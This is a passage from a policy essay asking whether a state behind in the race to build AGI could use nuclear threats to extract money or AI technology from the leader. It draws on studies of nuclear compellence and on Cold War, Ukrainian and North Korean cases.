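| It is poorer by 10 and has a 10% chance of losing everything later | 10.9% |

The leading state's limit is still 0.87 percent in every row if paying costs it only money. A lagging state that truly feared conquest could therefore easily outbid it.

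Cash might do little to prevent conquest, though, so a frightened state would probably ask for technology, which would change the leader's stake too. If handing over the technology gave the leading state a 1 percent chance of losing everything later, its critical risk would rise to about 1.9 percent, nearly the same as that of a lagging state with the same fear. If both sides thought their survival depended on the technology, both would accept much more risk.

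Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes a strong case that exclusion does threaten survival. Tan assumes that the first state to build AGI becomes so dominant that the second loses its sovereignty and receives a payoff of roughly zero. Coming second is then so bad that a rational state deploys its own AGI early, even when doing so could cause a catastrophe for everyone. A larger catastrophe wouldn't deter the state, because it would be ruined just the same if a rival's AGI failed. One of Tan's remedies is to guarantee the loser a large enough share of the prize.

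Tan's catastrophe is an AI accident, but a state that expected to lose its sovereignty anyway would also have less to lose in a nuclear crisis. The weak point is the assumption that coming second has a payoff of zero, because a state that can still destroy the leader's cities can probably keep its territory and its government.

The lagging state would therefore have trouble explaining why it fears conquest, since the working missiles it needs to make the threat also protect it. The fear makes sense if the state expects its missiles to work now but fail later, which would also be a reason to press its demand early. It might believe this even if it were false. In Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology. A state that fears a rival will soon be able to carry out a disarming strike could attack first, even if such a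 strike is technically impossible.

Even a state that sincerely fears for its survival would find it hard to prove, because any lagging state gets better terms if the leader thinks its survival is at stake. A greedy government would make the same claims as a frightened one. Winter-Levy gives another reason for doubt in the 80,000 Hours interview. Leaders know what a nuclear war would look like, but they can't be sure that living in a world where another state had won the AI race would be so bad. The leading state could reasonably expect its rival to risk living in that world rather than start a nuclear war.

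Actions would convince the leader more than speeches if a less worried state would find those actions too expensive. A lagging state could refuse the leader's cheap AI services, accept slower growth as a result, and spend heavily on hiding its missiles. If it called dependence on foreign AI intolerable but bought as much as it could, the leader would have little reason to believe it.

### Automatic and delegated launch

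A state could also try to make its threat more credible by giving up some control over its weapons. This is Ellsberg's first method, in which the threatener binds itself. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe two existing arrangements that partly do this. The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system, also known as Perimeter, was designed to trigger retaliation if it detected signs that an attack had destroyed the national leadership. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. It may contain an order to retaliate.

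Both arrangements make retaliation after a nuclear attack more certain. The lagging state would have to tie a launch to nonpayment to use them to collect money. The leading state would have good reason to doubt that it had done so, because the lagging state would want a secret way to turn the system off and could not easily prove that there wasn't one. If the leading state did believe the threat, it might prefer to attack the system before the deadline rather than pay.

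Delegating launch authority is a more believable threat because it doesn't require anyone to promise a suicidal attack. If a government lets lower-ranking commanders launch without further orders, an unauthorized or mistaken launch becomes more likely, and in brinkmanship that added danger puts pressure on the other side. Winter-Levy warns that states may delegate in this way to protect their deterrents from interference, and may also cut back communications or drive mobile launchers faster, which would make accidents more likely too.

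But the government can't easily choose how much danger it creates. With critical risks near 1 percent, a mistake of two or three percentage points would raise the danger far beyond what either state would accept, and nobody has good data for estimating the odds. The leading state might also delegate its own launch authority in response, which would add a second source of accidents.

Delegation also makes it harder to offer safety in return for payment. A demand backed by a risk of war works only if paying removes the risk. Commanders who have lost contact with their capital may not know that the two governments have reached a deal, and a new launch procedure could stay in place for years after the crisis. Both states would then still face the danger after the leading state had paid.

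## How often have nuclear threats forced concessions?

Nuclear threats have rarely forced concessions, but the exact rate is hard to establish because researchers disagree about which events to count. *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* (Logan, 2022) noted that recent statistical studies had produced conflicting results.

### Do nuclear-armed states get their way more often?

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) compiled 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. Sechser and Fuhrmann used these cases in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) to test whether nuclear weapons make such threats more effective, with a fuller account in *Standoffs* (2017), a chapter of their book. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force. Nuclear-armed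 challengers succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared to 32 percent for other challengers.

Once Sechser and Fuhrmann allowed for the stakes, conventional strength and other differences, the gap was small enough to be due to chance, so it doesn't show that nuclear weapons weaken a threat. They also found no sign that nuclear weapons help, even when they compared the sizes of the two arsenals or counted partial compliance as success. They think this is because threats work best when the challenger could seize what it wants, or could punish a refusal with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are little use for seizing things, and using them would usually do the challenger far more harm than the dispute is worth.

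Other studies examine international crises instead of threats. *Winning with the Bomb* (Beardsley and Asal 2009) covers crises from 1945 to 2000 and finds that nuclear states were more likely to prevail against opponents without nuclear weapons. The advantage faded when both sides had them. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) covers only crises between nuclear states, with 52 pairs of opponents in 20 crises, and finds that the side with more warheads was more likely to win. Kroenig argues that a larger arsenal lowers the damage a state expects from a nuclear war, so the state is willing to run a higher risk of one.

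Each camp thinks the other's data are unsound. In an online debate, Kroenig (2013) pointed out that almost nothing in the dataset of threats predicts success, not even conventional military power, and that in some versions of the analysis weaker states even do better. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85 percent of the entries in the crisis dataset contain no coercive threat at all. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers flew into the Congo on American aircraft to rescue hostages, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The dataset records this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither country had demanded anything of the other.

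Both datasets also contain very few nuclear threats. For example, nobody expected the United States to use nuclear weapons when it told Serbia to stop ethnic cleansing in Kosovo. *Compelling with the Bomb*, a 2024 draft by Downes and Glaser, found a nuclear threat tied to a demand in only 12 percent of Sechser and Fuhrmann's cases with nuclear-armed challengers, 17 percent of Kroenig's pairs and 6 percent of Beardsley and Asal's. So these studies mostly measure how nuclear-armed countries fare in ordinary disputes.

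### When the weaker side wins

Kroenig's result would put most lagging states at a disadvantage, since only Russia has an arsenal as large as America's. But the result depends on counting a state as superior if it has even one more warhead than its opponent. *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* (Fanlo and Sukin, 2023) instead tested every possible cut-off for superiority. Sukin described the results in the Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn’t Superior* (2023).

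The side with the larger arsenal had an advantage when superiority was defined as having at least one more warhead. That advantage disappeared in crises where one side had at least twice as many warheads as the other, and larger gaps were associated with failure for the stronger side. When one side had at least eighteen times as many warheads, the weaker side deterred its opponent 82 percent of the time. Fanlo and Sukin think this is because a much weaker state usually gives in before a crisis begins unless giving in would threaten its existence, so the weak states that do end up in a crisis are unusually determined.

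The 82 percent rests on a small number of cases, because there have been few crises between nuclear states and even fewer with such lopsided arsenals. Those cases also involved weak states holding off a stronger opponent, whereas a lagging state would be demanding something from one.

### What a success rate leaves out

Success rates are misleading because states choose what to demand. Suppose two states make demands on the same rich neighbour, and each gets nothing if it refuses. The neighbour would always agree to pay the stronger state 40, and would agree to pay it 100 half the time. The stronger state asks for 100, which is worth 50 on average. The weaker state could always get 5 and could get 8 half the time, so it asks for 5. Over many disputes, the weaker state's demands always succeed and the stronger state's succeed half the time, but the stronger state collects ten times as much.

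A lagging state could therefore succeed every time by asking for very little. If nuclear-armed states have a low success rate, it might be because they ask for a lot.

Lists of threats also leave out opponents that give in before they are threatened. Suppose six governments out of ten concede because they fear nuclear weapons, before anyone threatens them. The other four are threatened, and one concedes. The weapons have worked in seven cases out of ten, but the list would show one success in four.

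Researchers call distortions like these selection effects. Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for them by checking whether nuclear states choose disputes that are harder to win. By their measure, nuclear states don't, since 51 percent of their demands were about territory or leadership, compared with 72 percent for other challengers. Their result didn't change in a model that estimated both the chance of a threat being made and its chance of success. These checks are useful, but they can't measure how much each challenger asked for relative to what it could have got.

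### Ten nuclear threats since 1945

In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser (2026) base their whole account on selection effects and distinguish two ways a state can come to make a nuclear threat.

On the selection route, a dispute escalates in steps, and either side can back down at each one. Both sides take the nuclear weapons into account when deciding whether to continue. By the time one makes a nuclear threat, the governments that cared little or were badly outmatched have already backed down. Those that remain are fairly evenly matched, so the size of their arsenals no longer predicts who will win. The outcome depends on what each side does during the crisis to show how much it cares.

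A nuclear threat can surprise a target that entered the dispute without expecting nuclear weapons to matter. The target had no chance to drop out beforehand and must suddenly take those weapons into account. A threatening state with a much larger arsenal then has a real advantage.

The 2024 draft counts a case only if a nuclear-armed state demanded a change in the status quo and backed the demand with an open or implied nuclear threat. It finds ten such threats in nine cases.

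| Year | Threatener and target | Demand | Route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States, Japan | Surrender | Surprise | Success |
| 1956 | Soviet Union, Britain and France | Leave the Suez Canal area | Surprise | Failure |
| 1958 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Selection | Failure |
| 1961 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Selection | Failure |
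| 1962 | United States, Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Both | Success |
| June 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Resume border talks | Selection | Failure |
| August 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Resume border talks | Selection | Success |
| October 1969 | United States, Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Selection | Failure |
| 1973 | United States, Egypt | Drop a request for American and Soviet troops | Surprise | Failure |
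| 2001–02 | India, Pakistan | Stop supporting terrorists and hand over 20 suspects | Selection | Failure |

Three successes in ten is a rate of 30 percent, but ten cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

Scholars also disagree about how to code some cases. Britain and France left Suez in 1956, and Sechser and Fuhrmann count this as a Soviet success in their tables. Downes and Glaser count it as a failure because the British thought the Soviet threat was a bluff, and nearly all historians credit American economic pressure for the withdrawal. Downes and Glaser count August 1969 as a success, while Sechser and Fuhrmann list it as a failure.

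Nuclear talk is far more common than this list suggests. Perkovich's *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* (2026) reports that German researchers compiled a 257-page index of Russian nuclear statements and foreign responses from the war in Ukraine up to June 2023. Downes and Glaser include none of those statements in their list, although they warn that Russia might make a nuclear demand if it were losing.

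### Japan, 1945

On 6 August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb, killing at least 70,000 people in the initial blast. President Truman then warned Japan to expect more such attacks unless it surrendered. Japan's leaders had not known the bomb existed, so this is the clearest case of surprise. Three days later the United States bombed Nagasaki, and on 15 August Japan accepted the Allied terms.

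The Soviet Union also invaded Manchuria on the day of the Nagasaki bombing, and historians still argue about which event mattered more. Japan's cabinet expected more atomic bombs but remained divided until Emperor Hirohito intervened. Downes and Glaser conclude that the bombs played at least a significant part.

This case is almost useless as a guide to bargaining over AI, because Japan could not retaliate, the two countries were already at war, and the United States had just shown that it would use nuclear weapons.

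### Cuba, 1962

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev thought he could get nuclear missiles into Cuba and make them operational before the Americans noticed. American intelligence found them, and President Kennedy demanded their removal, blockaded the island, prepared an invasion and twice raised the alert level of American forces.

Khrushchev decided on 25 October to offer to withdraw the missiles, before news of the second alert had reached Moscow. He did so because he believed that the Americans were about to invade Cuba and that a conventional war there would turn nuclear. His terms also depended on how great he thought the danger was. He asked only for a promise not to invade Cuba when he heard about the alert, but after no attack came, he also asked the United States to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

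Khrushchev got both a pledge not to invade Cuba and the removal of American Jupiter missiles from Turkey, although Kennedy agreed to the second only in private. Downes and Glaser therefore treat Cuba as a partial success for each side. For a lagging state, this is the most encouraging of the three cases, because a poorer country with a much smaller arsenal got something from a richer one. But the Soviet Union had to remove its own missiles from Cuba in exchange, and the Jupiters were a small concession that Kennedy could hide from the public.

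### The Sino-Soviet crisis, 1969

In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island, killing about 30 soldiers. Mao Zedong seems to have intended a limited reprisal for earlier border incidents, but Soviet leaders feared a large invasion. They wanted China to resume border talks, but China ignored them.

The first nuclear threat came in June, when Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites. It achieved nothing, probably because Mao didn't believe that Moscow cared much about the border. In August Soviet diplomats began asking other governments, including the United States, how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear facilities. The director of the CIA told reporters about the inquiries, and China's leaders became alarmed. They ordered people and industry to be evacuated from large cities and told residents to dig shelters.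 On 7 October China agreed to talks and dropped its earlier condition that Moscow admit the border treaties were unequal.

The Soviet Union had about the same nuclear advantage in June as in August, so the balance of forces can't explain why only the later threat worked. Downes and Glaser argue that it worked because the Soviet Union had finally shown how much it cared. Another explanation is that China, having learned that the United States wanted better relations, thought talks with Moscow would help.

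Moscow gained little beyond the talks themselves, in which China gave no ground and Moscow made most of the concessions. Sechser and Fuhrmann call this a "feeble" success. Downes and Glaser reply that Moscow had demanded only talks and, once it got them, stopped its nuclear threats. A lagging state could likewise get the leading state to discuss sharing AI but not to share it.

### Would a demand for AI gains meet the conditions for success?

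In all three successes, the threatener had a large nuclear advantage. Japan had no nuclear weapons in 1945, the United States had far more than the Soviet Union in 1962, and Soviet leaders in 1969 believed they could destroy China's small arsenal in a first strike. A lagging state would not have this advantage. It would have rough parity at best, and it would face certain devastation if a war started. Downes and Glaser argue that differences in arsenal size stop mattering once both sides can destroy each other, so a smaller arsenal would not by itself make the demand fail.

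The closest match to a lagging nuclear power's position is the Soviet Union's in the Berlin crises. The Soviet Union was poorer than the United States, had far fewer nuclear weapons, and wanted the Western powers to give up something they already held. Khrushchev backed the demand with dozens of nuclear tests, then extended his deadlines and finally dropped them. American officials concluded that he wasn't serious. West Berlin was a more promising target than AI gains would be, because it lay deep inside territory that Soviet forces controlled.

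Much would depend on which side cared more, as in brinkmanship generally. Downes and Glaser add that the threatener's stake must also be large in absolute terms, or the target will assume the threat is a bluff. A demand for technology might meet this condition, but a demand for cash probably would not.

Military weakness would help a lagging state make its nuclear threats credible. When a state could get what it wants with conventional forces, its opponent has reason to doubt that it would use nuclear weapons instead. A lagging state has no conventional way to capture another country's AI industry, so its opponent would not have this reason for doubt.

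The norm against using nuclear weapons first would weaken the demand. Downes and Glaser expect governments to ignore the norm when their vital interests are in danger, but few outsiders would see a larger share of someone else's growth as a vital interest. Sechser and Fuhrmann expect a state that used nuclear weapons for gain to face sanctions and isolation. These would especially hurt a state that wanted foreign chips, models and customers.

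Surprise might make a nuclear threat slightly more effective. The leading state knows its rival has nuclear weapons, but it might not expect a nuclear threat over export controls. According to Downes and Glaser, an unexpected threat from a state without a larger arsenal can still reveal that the state cares more about the dispute than its opponent had thought. The effect would be weaker if the leading state had expected the demand for years and kept its controls anyway, because it would then have chosen to stay in the dispute knowing the danger. Governments make the same choice on the selection route, where one threat in six succeeded, or two in seven if Cuba is included.

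### Has any nuclear threat sought money or technology?

None of the ten threats came with a demand for money or technology. Sechser and Fuhrmann's broader tables have 51 entries for demands that nuclear-armed states backed with any kind of force between 1945 and 2001, and none of those was for money or technology either. Most were for the target to withdraw troops, stop helping rebels, release hostages or accept a peace plan.

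The demands closest to economic ones were for access to shipping routes. Britain told Egypt to reopen the Suez Canal in 1956, and Israel told Egypt to reopen the Gulf of Aqaba in 1967. Both demands failed, and neither involved a nuclear threat.

Only seven of the 51 entries had a nuclear-armed target, and the challenger's arsenal was not clearly smaller in any of those seven. The tables therefore provide little evidence about demands by a weaker nuclear state on a stronger one.

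Two cases that Downes and Glaser set aside, Israel in 1973 and Pakistan in 1990, look more like requests for help. Both countries used nuclear signals to try to draw the United States into a crisis on their behalf. They were asking a friendly power to deal with a common problem, and neither was threatening to attack the United States.

Such demands may be absent because governments expected them to fail, or because richer states gave something before anyone had to make a threat. Downes and Glaser doubt the second explanation. They argue that a nuclear threat would be plausible only over something valuable, so observers would notice the concession. They also argue that a target would do better to wait and see whether the threat came.

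Datasets of past nuclear threats may be a less reliable guide to concessions over AI. A leading state could loosen its export controls one licence at a time, earn money from the sales and describe the change as trade policy. Even if fear of a nuclear rival played some part in the decision, no dataset of threats would record it.

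## Have nuclear-armed states obtained wealth or technology from richer rivals?

Poorer nuclear states have obtained both money and technology from richer rivals, although no state is on record as using a nuclear threat to demand either. In four cases since the 1970s, the richer side sold machines on credit, supplied fuel, wrote off debt or paid to dismantle missiles. One hypothesis that would explain most of this is that richer states pay for weapons to be given up, frozen or secured, but not to be spared an attack. If it is right, a lagging state that intends to keep its arsenal has less to bargain with than its ability to destroy cities suggests.

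### The Soviet Union at nuclear parity

By the early 1970s the Soviet Union's nuclear arsenal was roughly as strong as that of the United States, but its civilian technology was well behind. It wanted Western computers, machine tools and chemical plants, and loans to buy them. The main obstacle was CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in which the United States and its allies had agreed since 1949 on what not to sell to communist countries.

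Parity didn't end the controls or secure ordinary trading terms for the Soviet Union. In October 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a trade agreement that would have given Soviet goods the same tariffs as those of most other countries. But two months earlier, the Soviet government had begun charging emigrants, most of them Jews, for their higher education, sometimes tens of thousands of dollars each. *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment* (Pregelj, 2005) describes how Congress responded with a law that denied normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration.

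In this case, the richer state made the demands. Soviet officials stopped collecting the fees in late 1972, while Congress was still debating the emigration law, but they rejected the final version as interference in their domestic affairs and repudiated the trade agreement in January 1975. Money may have been part of the reason, because Congress had also limited loans from the Export-Import Bank, the American government's export lender, to $300 million over four years. Senator Henry Jackson, who led the campaign for the law, blamed Soviet disappointment over that limit, according to JTA's *Jackson Disappointment over Limits of U.S. Funds for Siberian Development*. The limit was still in force when President George H. W. Bush moved to waive the emigration conditions in December 1990, according to a statement in The American Presidency Project.

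The Soviet Union did better with America's allies, which mostly treated such sales as ordinary business. *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports that West Germany and France supplied about $7 billion in official export credits to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe in 1977. Japan supplied nearly $5 billion, and the United States $945 million. The Italian carmaker Fiat helped build a car factory at Tolyatti with some $550 million of Western equipment. About 2,500 Western technicians worked on it, and as many Soviet technicians trained in Italy.

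The Soviet Union's bargaining power in these deals came from being a valued customer that could also buy elsewhere. When the United States tried in 1962 to stop its allies from selling steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline, Britain ignored the embargo and the Soviet Union expanded its own pipe production. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) found that the pipeline was finished only a year late.

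Computers are the closest parallel to AI chips, and Western governments guarded them more carefully. Western firms sold the Soviet Union about $150 million worth between 1972 and 1977, of which $44 million came directly from the United States. CoCom blocked sales of the most advanced machines, and OTA knew of only one Soviet order for a plant to make computer parts, a Japanese factory for memory devices. Cain's *Computers and the Cold War* describes how the United States let Britain sell slower computers to the East, to keep it in CoCom, while strictly controlling faster ones. The United States made this concession to an ally that had computers to sell, and Soviet missiles played no obvious part in it.

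If parity had bought access to computing, the Soviet lag should have started to shrink around 1970. OTA compared the first commercial installation of several American machines with the first industrial production of similar Soviet ones:

| American computer | Similar Soviet computer | Soviet production began | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 650 | Ural 1 | 1955 | 1 |
| IBM 702 | Ural 4 | 1962 | 7 |
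| IBM 1620 | Nairi 1 | 1964 | 4 |
| IBM 7094 | BESM-6 | 1966 | 4 |
| IBM 360 series | ES series | 1972–73 | 6–8 |

Only the last row dates from the period of parity, so the evidence is weak, but the lag was certainly not shrinking. Export controls weren't the only cause of the lag. Soviet designers had little contact with the people who used their machines, and central planning slowed the spread of anything new. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes Soviet institutions competing for the restricted computers that did get through. Cappiello (2010) concludes in *Minding the Gap* that policies on both sides maintained and widened the gap.

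*Cold War Computer Arms Race*, published by Marine Corps University, takes a less dismissive view of what the Soviet Union gained. It argues that the 1970s thaw gave Soviet engineers useful access to technology with military uses, partly because cooperation made theft easier. That is compatible with a persistent lag, because a country can improve its weapons with foreign computers and still be years behind in making computers.

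CoCom's members agreed to lift many of their restrictions only in June 1990. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued for relaxing them because the Berlin Wall had fallen and democracy was emerging in Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union still had tens of thousands of warheads, but it looked much less likely to use them.

### The Soviet collapse

A year later the Soviet economy was failing. Grigory Yavlinsky, a Russian economist, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, proposed a "grand bargain" in which Western governments would pay for a Soviet move to democracy and free markets. Allison spoke of aid on the scale of the Marshall Plan, $15 billion to $30 billion a year for several years, according to a report archived by Yabloko, the party Yavlinsky later co-founded. The money would come in stages, as Soviet leaders carried out each reform.

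Part of the argument was about nuclear weapons. Allison (1991), in *Would the West's Billions Pay Off?*, warned that a violent Soviet break-up would carry higher and less controllable risks of chaos, civil war and even nuclear war than any event since the Second World War. *The idea of a deal between Mr Gorbachev and the West*, a press report from the time, accused the two men of "a little intellectual blackmail".

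If this was blackmail, it was unusual because the danger was that the Soviet government might lose control of its country, not that it would launch a nuclear attack. The government didn't have to prove its resolve to make that danger believable. In Schelling's terms, this was a threat that left something to chance, except that no government had to raise the risk on purpose.

Mikhail Gorbachev still raised little money when he appealed to the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies in London on 17 July 1991. He had something to offer them, since he and President Bush had that morning settled the last obstacle to START, a treaty to cut long-range nuclear forces. The G7 leaders received the news very well, according to the G7 Research Group's *Joint Press Conference Given by the Prime Minister, Mr. John Major* (1991). But Gorbachev went home with only an association with the International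 Monetary Fund and promises of technical help, much as The Christian Science Monitor's *West's Summit Could Be Diverted by 'Grand Bargain'* had predicted.

The Monitor's writer thought that massive aid was more likely to be wasted than to revive the Soviet economy. Someone who took the nuclear danger seriously could still refuse to pay, because nobody could show that $15 billion a year would hold the Soviet Union together. After the failed coup in August, it was also unclear who would receive the money. Stanley Fischer, an economist who worked on the plan, told The Harvard Crimson in *More Than They Bargained For* that the plan had assumed a coherent central government.

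In November 1991 Congress did authorize $400 million from the defence budget to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons, in a programme named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The Senate vote was 86 to 8. The Cato Institute's *The Nunn-Lugar Act*, though hostile to the programme, says that the firmest opponents of foreign aid saw the value of the effort. The $400 million was less than 3 percent of the lowest annual figure Allison had mentioned.

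Nunn-Lugar lasted far longer than the grand bargain. Spending grew to more than $1 billion a year across three government departments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. The National Security Archive's *About the Nunn-Lugar Project* calls the programme key to gathering the former Soviet arsenal inside Russia. Russia let the original agreement lapse in 2013, but by then the programme had paid to destroy many missiles, submarines and bombers.

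### Ukraine

Ukraine became independent with about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its soil, more than Britain, France and China had combined, and some 2,500 tactical ones. In *The Trilateral Process*, Pifer (2011), a former American ambassador to Kyiv, describes how Ukraine gave them up.

Ukraine was in a weak position to keep the nuclear weapons on its territory. Both governments said that launching the missiles required orders from Moscow as well as Kyiv. Soon after independence, Ukrainian officials met privately with missile officers to work out what an independent force would require. It would need its own control system, a supply of tritium (a radioactive gas that boosts an explosion and decays within years) and a way to replace ageing warheads without a test site. This would cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions. The government never mentioned the review in public,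 possibly because doing so would have weakened its bargaining position.

Ukrainian officials instead bargained over the terms of the handover. They wanted security guarantees, help with the cost of destroying missiles and silos, and payment for the highly enriched uranium in the warheads, which Russia could dilute and sell as reactor fuel. American officials wanted Russia to be the only nuclear state to emerge from the Soviet Union. According to Pifer, nobody in Washington seriously feared that Ukraine would threaten or attack the United States, so the Americans can't have been paying to avoid an attack.

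In the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994), signed in Moscow, the presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine agreed to an exchange of warheads for reactor fuel. Within ten months, Russia would send Ukraine fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to start the fuel deliveries and promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling. Because the warheads and fuel moved in instalments, neither side had to trust the other with much at a time.

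Ukraine had more trouble getting paid for the tactical warheads because it had already sent them to Russia by May 1992. Russian negotiators eventually agreed to write off between $400 million and $520 million of Ukrainian debt, but they would put the promise only in a private letter because they feared that other former Soviet republics would ask for the same.

American officials valued Ukraine's share of the uranium at about $1 billion, according to Deseret News' *3-Way Pact Sets Stage for Ukraine Disarmament*. The debt relief and promised dismantling money bring the total to at most $1.7 billion, about what Ukraine owed Russia for natural gas. Most of that total was the market price of the uranium and the cost of scrapping the missiles. Ukraine also gained a better relationship with the United States, which by March 1994 was planning $700 million in aid, including the dismantling funds.

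The security promises were weaker than Ukraine had wanted. It had proposed a treaty, but American officials refused, and they read into the negotiating record a statement that the word for "guarantee" in the Ukrainian and Russian texts meant only the English "assurance". In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Russia and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and to refrain from force and economic coercion, but they did not promise to defend it. If anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, they would seek action by the UN Security Council.

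The physical exchange went smoothly, and the last warheads left by 1 June 1996, but the assurances failed. Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes* noted on the statement's twentieth anniversary that Ukraine had never invoked the memorandum, even when Russia used trade sanctions against it in 2013. Russia seized Crimea weeks after that anniversary and launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022. The United States and Britain sent weapons and money but no troops. Ukraine had received the fuel while it still had warheads to withhold, but it had none left by the time it needed the assurances.

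### North Korea

North Korea received its best offer in 1994, 12 years before its first nuclear test. American officials suspected that its reactors were part of a secret weapons programme, and the dispute came close to war that spring, according to CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland.

The Agreed Framework ended the crisis in October. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactors, eventually dismantle them and stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons. In return, the United States agreed to arrange for two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material, and to supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was finished. The two governments also agreed to lower trade barriers, and the United States promised formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons, according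 to the NTI, a nuclear security non-profit.

North Korea received oil but never got the reactors. KEDO, an international consortium, was supposed to complete them by 2003, but workers only began excavating for the reactor buildings in September 2001, according to NTI's *Geumho-Jigu Light Water Reactor Site*. Meanwhile, North Korea had secretly started enriching uranium, which gave it a second route to the bomb. The encyclopedia article *Agreed Framework* quotes Joel Wit, who coordinated the American side of the deal until 2000, as saying that officials had known about the cheating since 1998. They kept sending oil, presumably because they still valued the freeze on North Korea's existing reactors.

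The arrangement collapsed in late 2002, when American officials confronted North Korea about the enrichment and KEDO stopped the oil shipments. North Korea restarted its reactor, left the treaty, and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions within a week of the test, though talks continued. In February 2007 the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea offered up to a million tonnes of fuel oil, or aid of equal value, if North Korea disabled its nuclear facilities. North Korea shut down its main reactor, blew up the cooling tower, and received much of the fuel. Then the talks failed in a dispute over verification, and North Korea tested again in 2009. By the end of 2017 the Security Council had banned most of its main exports, including coal and textiles. In 2019 Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle the main nuclear complex in exchange for relief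 from the most important sanctions, but President Trump refused.

North Korea was offered less as it became much better armed. Its nuclear weapons may not be the only reason, since its record of cheating probably explains part of the change. But the later offers were still in exchange for limits on its facilities and weapons, and nobody offered it regular payments for not attacking Seoul or Los Angeles.

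### Leverage from weapons not yet built

Nuclear latency is the ability to build a bomb without having built one. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) argues that there is a "sweet spot" for using it to extract concessions. A state with too little capacity can't credibly threaten to build a bomb, while one with too much can easily make the threat but has trouble convincing others that it will stop if they concede.

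The sweet spot roughly matches the stage at which a state can produce fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of a weapon, according to New Books Network's summary of Volpe's later book, *Leveraging Latency* (2023). The book compares Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran. Volpe counts some successes by states with latency against superpowers, but many more failures.

Matthew Fuhrmann, who worked with Sechser on the record of nuclear threats, has also studied whether latency, the ability to build nuclear weapons without having them, can deter. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter of his 2024 book, lists three ways it could work. A state under pressure might respond by building weapons; it might build them during a conflict and strike later; or its opponents might doubt that it is really unarmed. NSI's *Influence Without Arms* (2025) summarizes Fuhrmann's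 finding that adversaries are more likely to adopt favourable policies towards latent states that hold back from pursuing a bomb. States that actively pursue one often meet entrenched opposition and may face preventive strikes.

Few of these benefits are financial. In *Reaping Rewards*, Fuhrmann (2024) statistically tests four outcomes: deadly military disputes, international crises, foreign policy preferences and American troop deployments. This work supports the idea that states can gain influence from being able to build nuclear weapons, even if they haven't built them, but the evidence that they can obtain payment comes from a handful of cases like North Korea's.

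Volpe's argument explains why a state might win more concessions with a weapon it hasn't built than with one it has. Its rival can verify that a reactor stays shut, or have inspectors count the fuel rods. A state that already has hundreds of warheads and intends to keep them can only promise not to use them, and its rival can't verify in advance that it will keep that promise. The rival's own deterrent was also already securing that restraint without any concessions.

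### Where the hypothesis fits badly

Ukraine fits the hypothesis best, and Nunn-Lugar fits it nearly as well. North Korea in 1994 is less clear, because the United States also wanted to avoid a war that could have devastated South Korea. The dispute was about North Korea's reactors, so freezing them also removed the reason for war. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the payment was for the freeze and how much was for avoiding war.

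The Soviet Union under nuclear parity fits the hypothesis worst. It obtained factories, credits and some computers without giving up any weapons in return. Most of this was commerce, which the hypothesis doesn't cover, but some Western supporters of détente also had a political aim. According to OTA, they thought trade would bind the Soviet economy to the West and make Soviet leaders more cautious. Subsidized credit given for that purpose is a kind of payment for peace, even if nobody demanded it. By 1979, OTA had found little evidence that the trade had changed Soviet behaviour.

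Aid to Russia after the Soviet collapse is another partial exception. In April 1992 the G7 countries backed a multibillion-dollar package for the former Soviet Union (Allison 1992, *Marshalling an Effective Aid Package*). The package was meant to support economic reform, and no warheads were exchanged for it. The donors surely feared what a bankrupt nuclear power might become, but they also hoped for a friendly, democratic Russia. A lagging state that was making threats would have trouble inspiring that kind of hope.

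A larger problem is that none of the four governments explicitly threatened to attack unless it was paid. The cases show only what richer states bought when someone offered them weapons, not how they would have responded to an open demand for money. The hypothesis may hold only because nobody has seriously tried making such a demand.

### What a state could sell and still keep its arsenal

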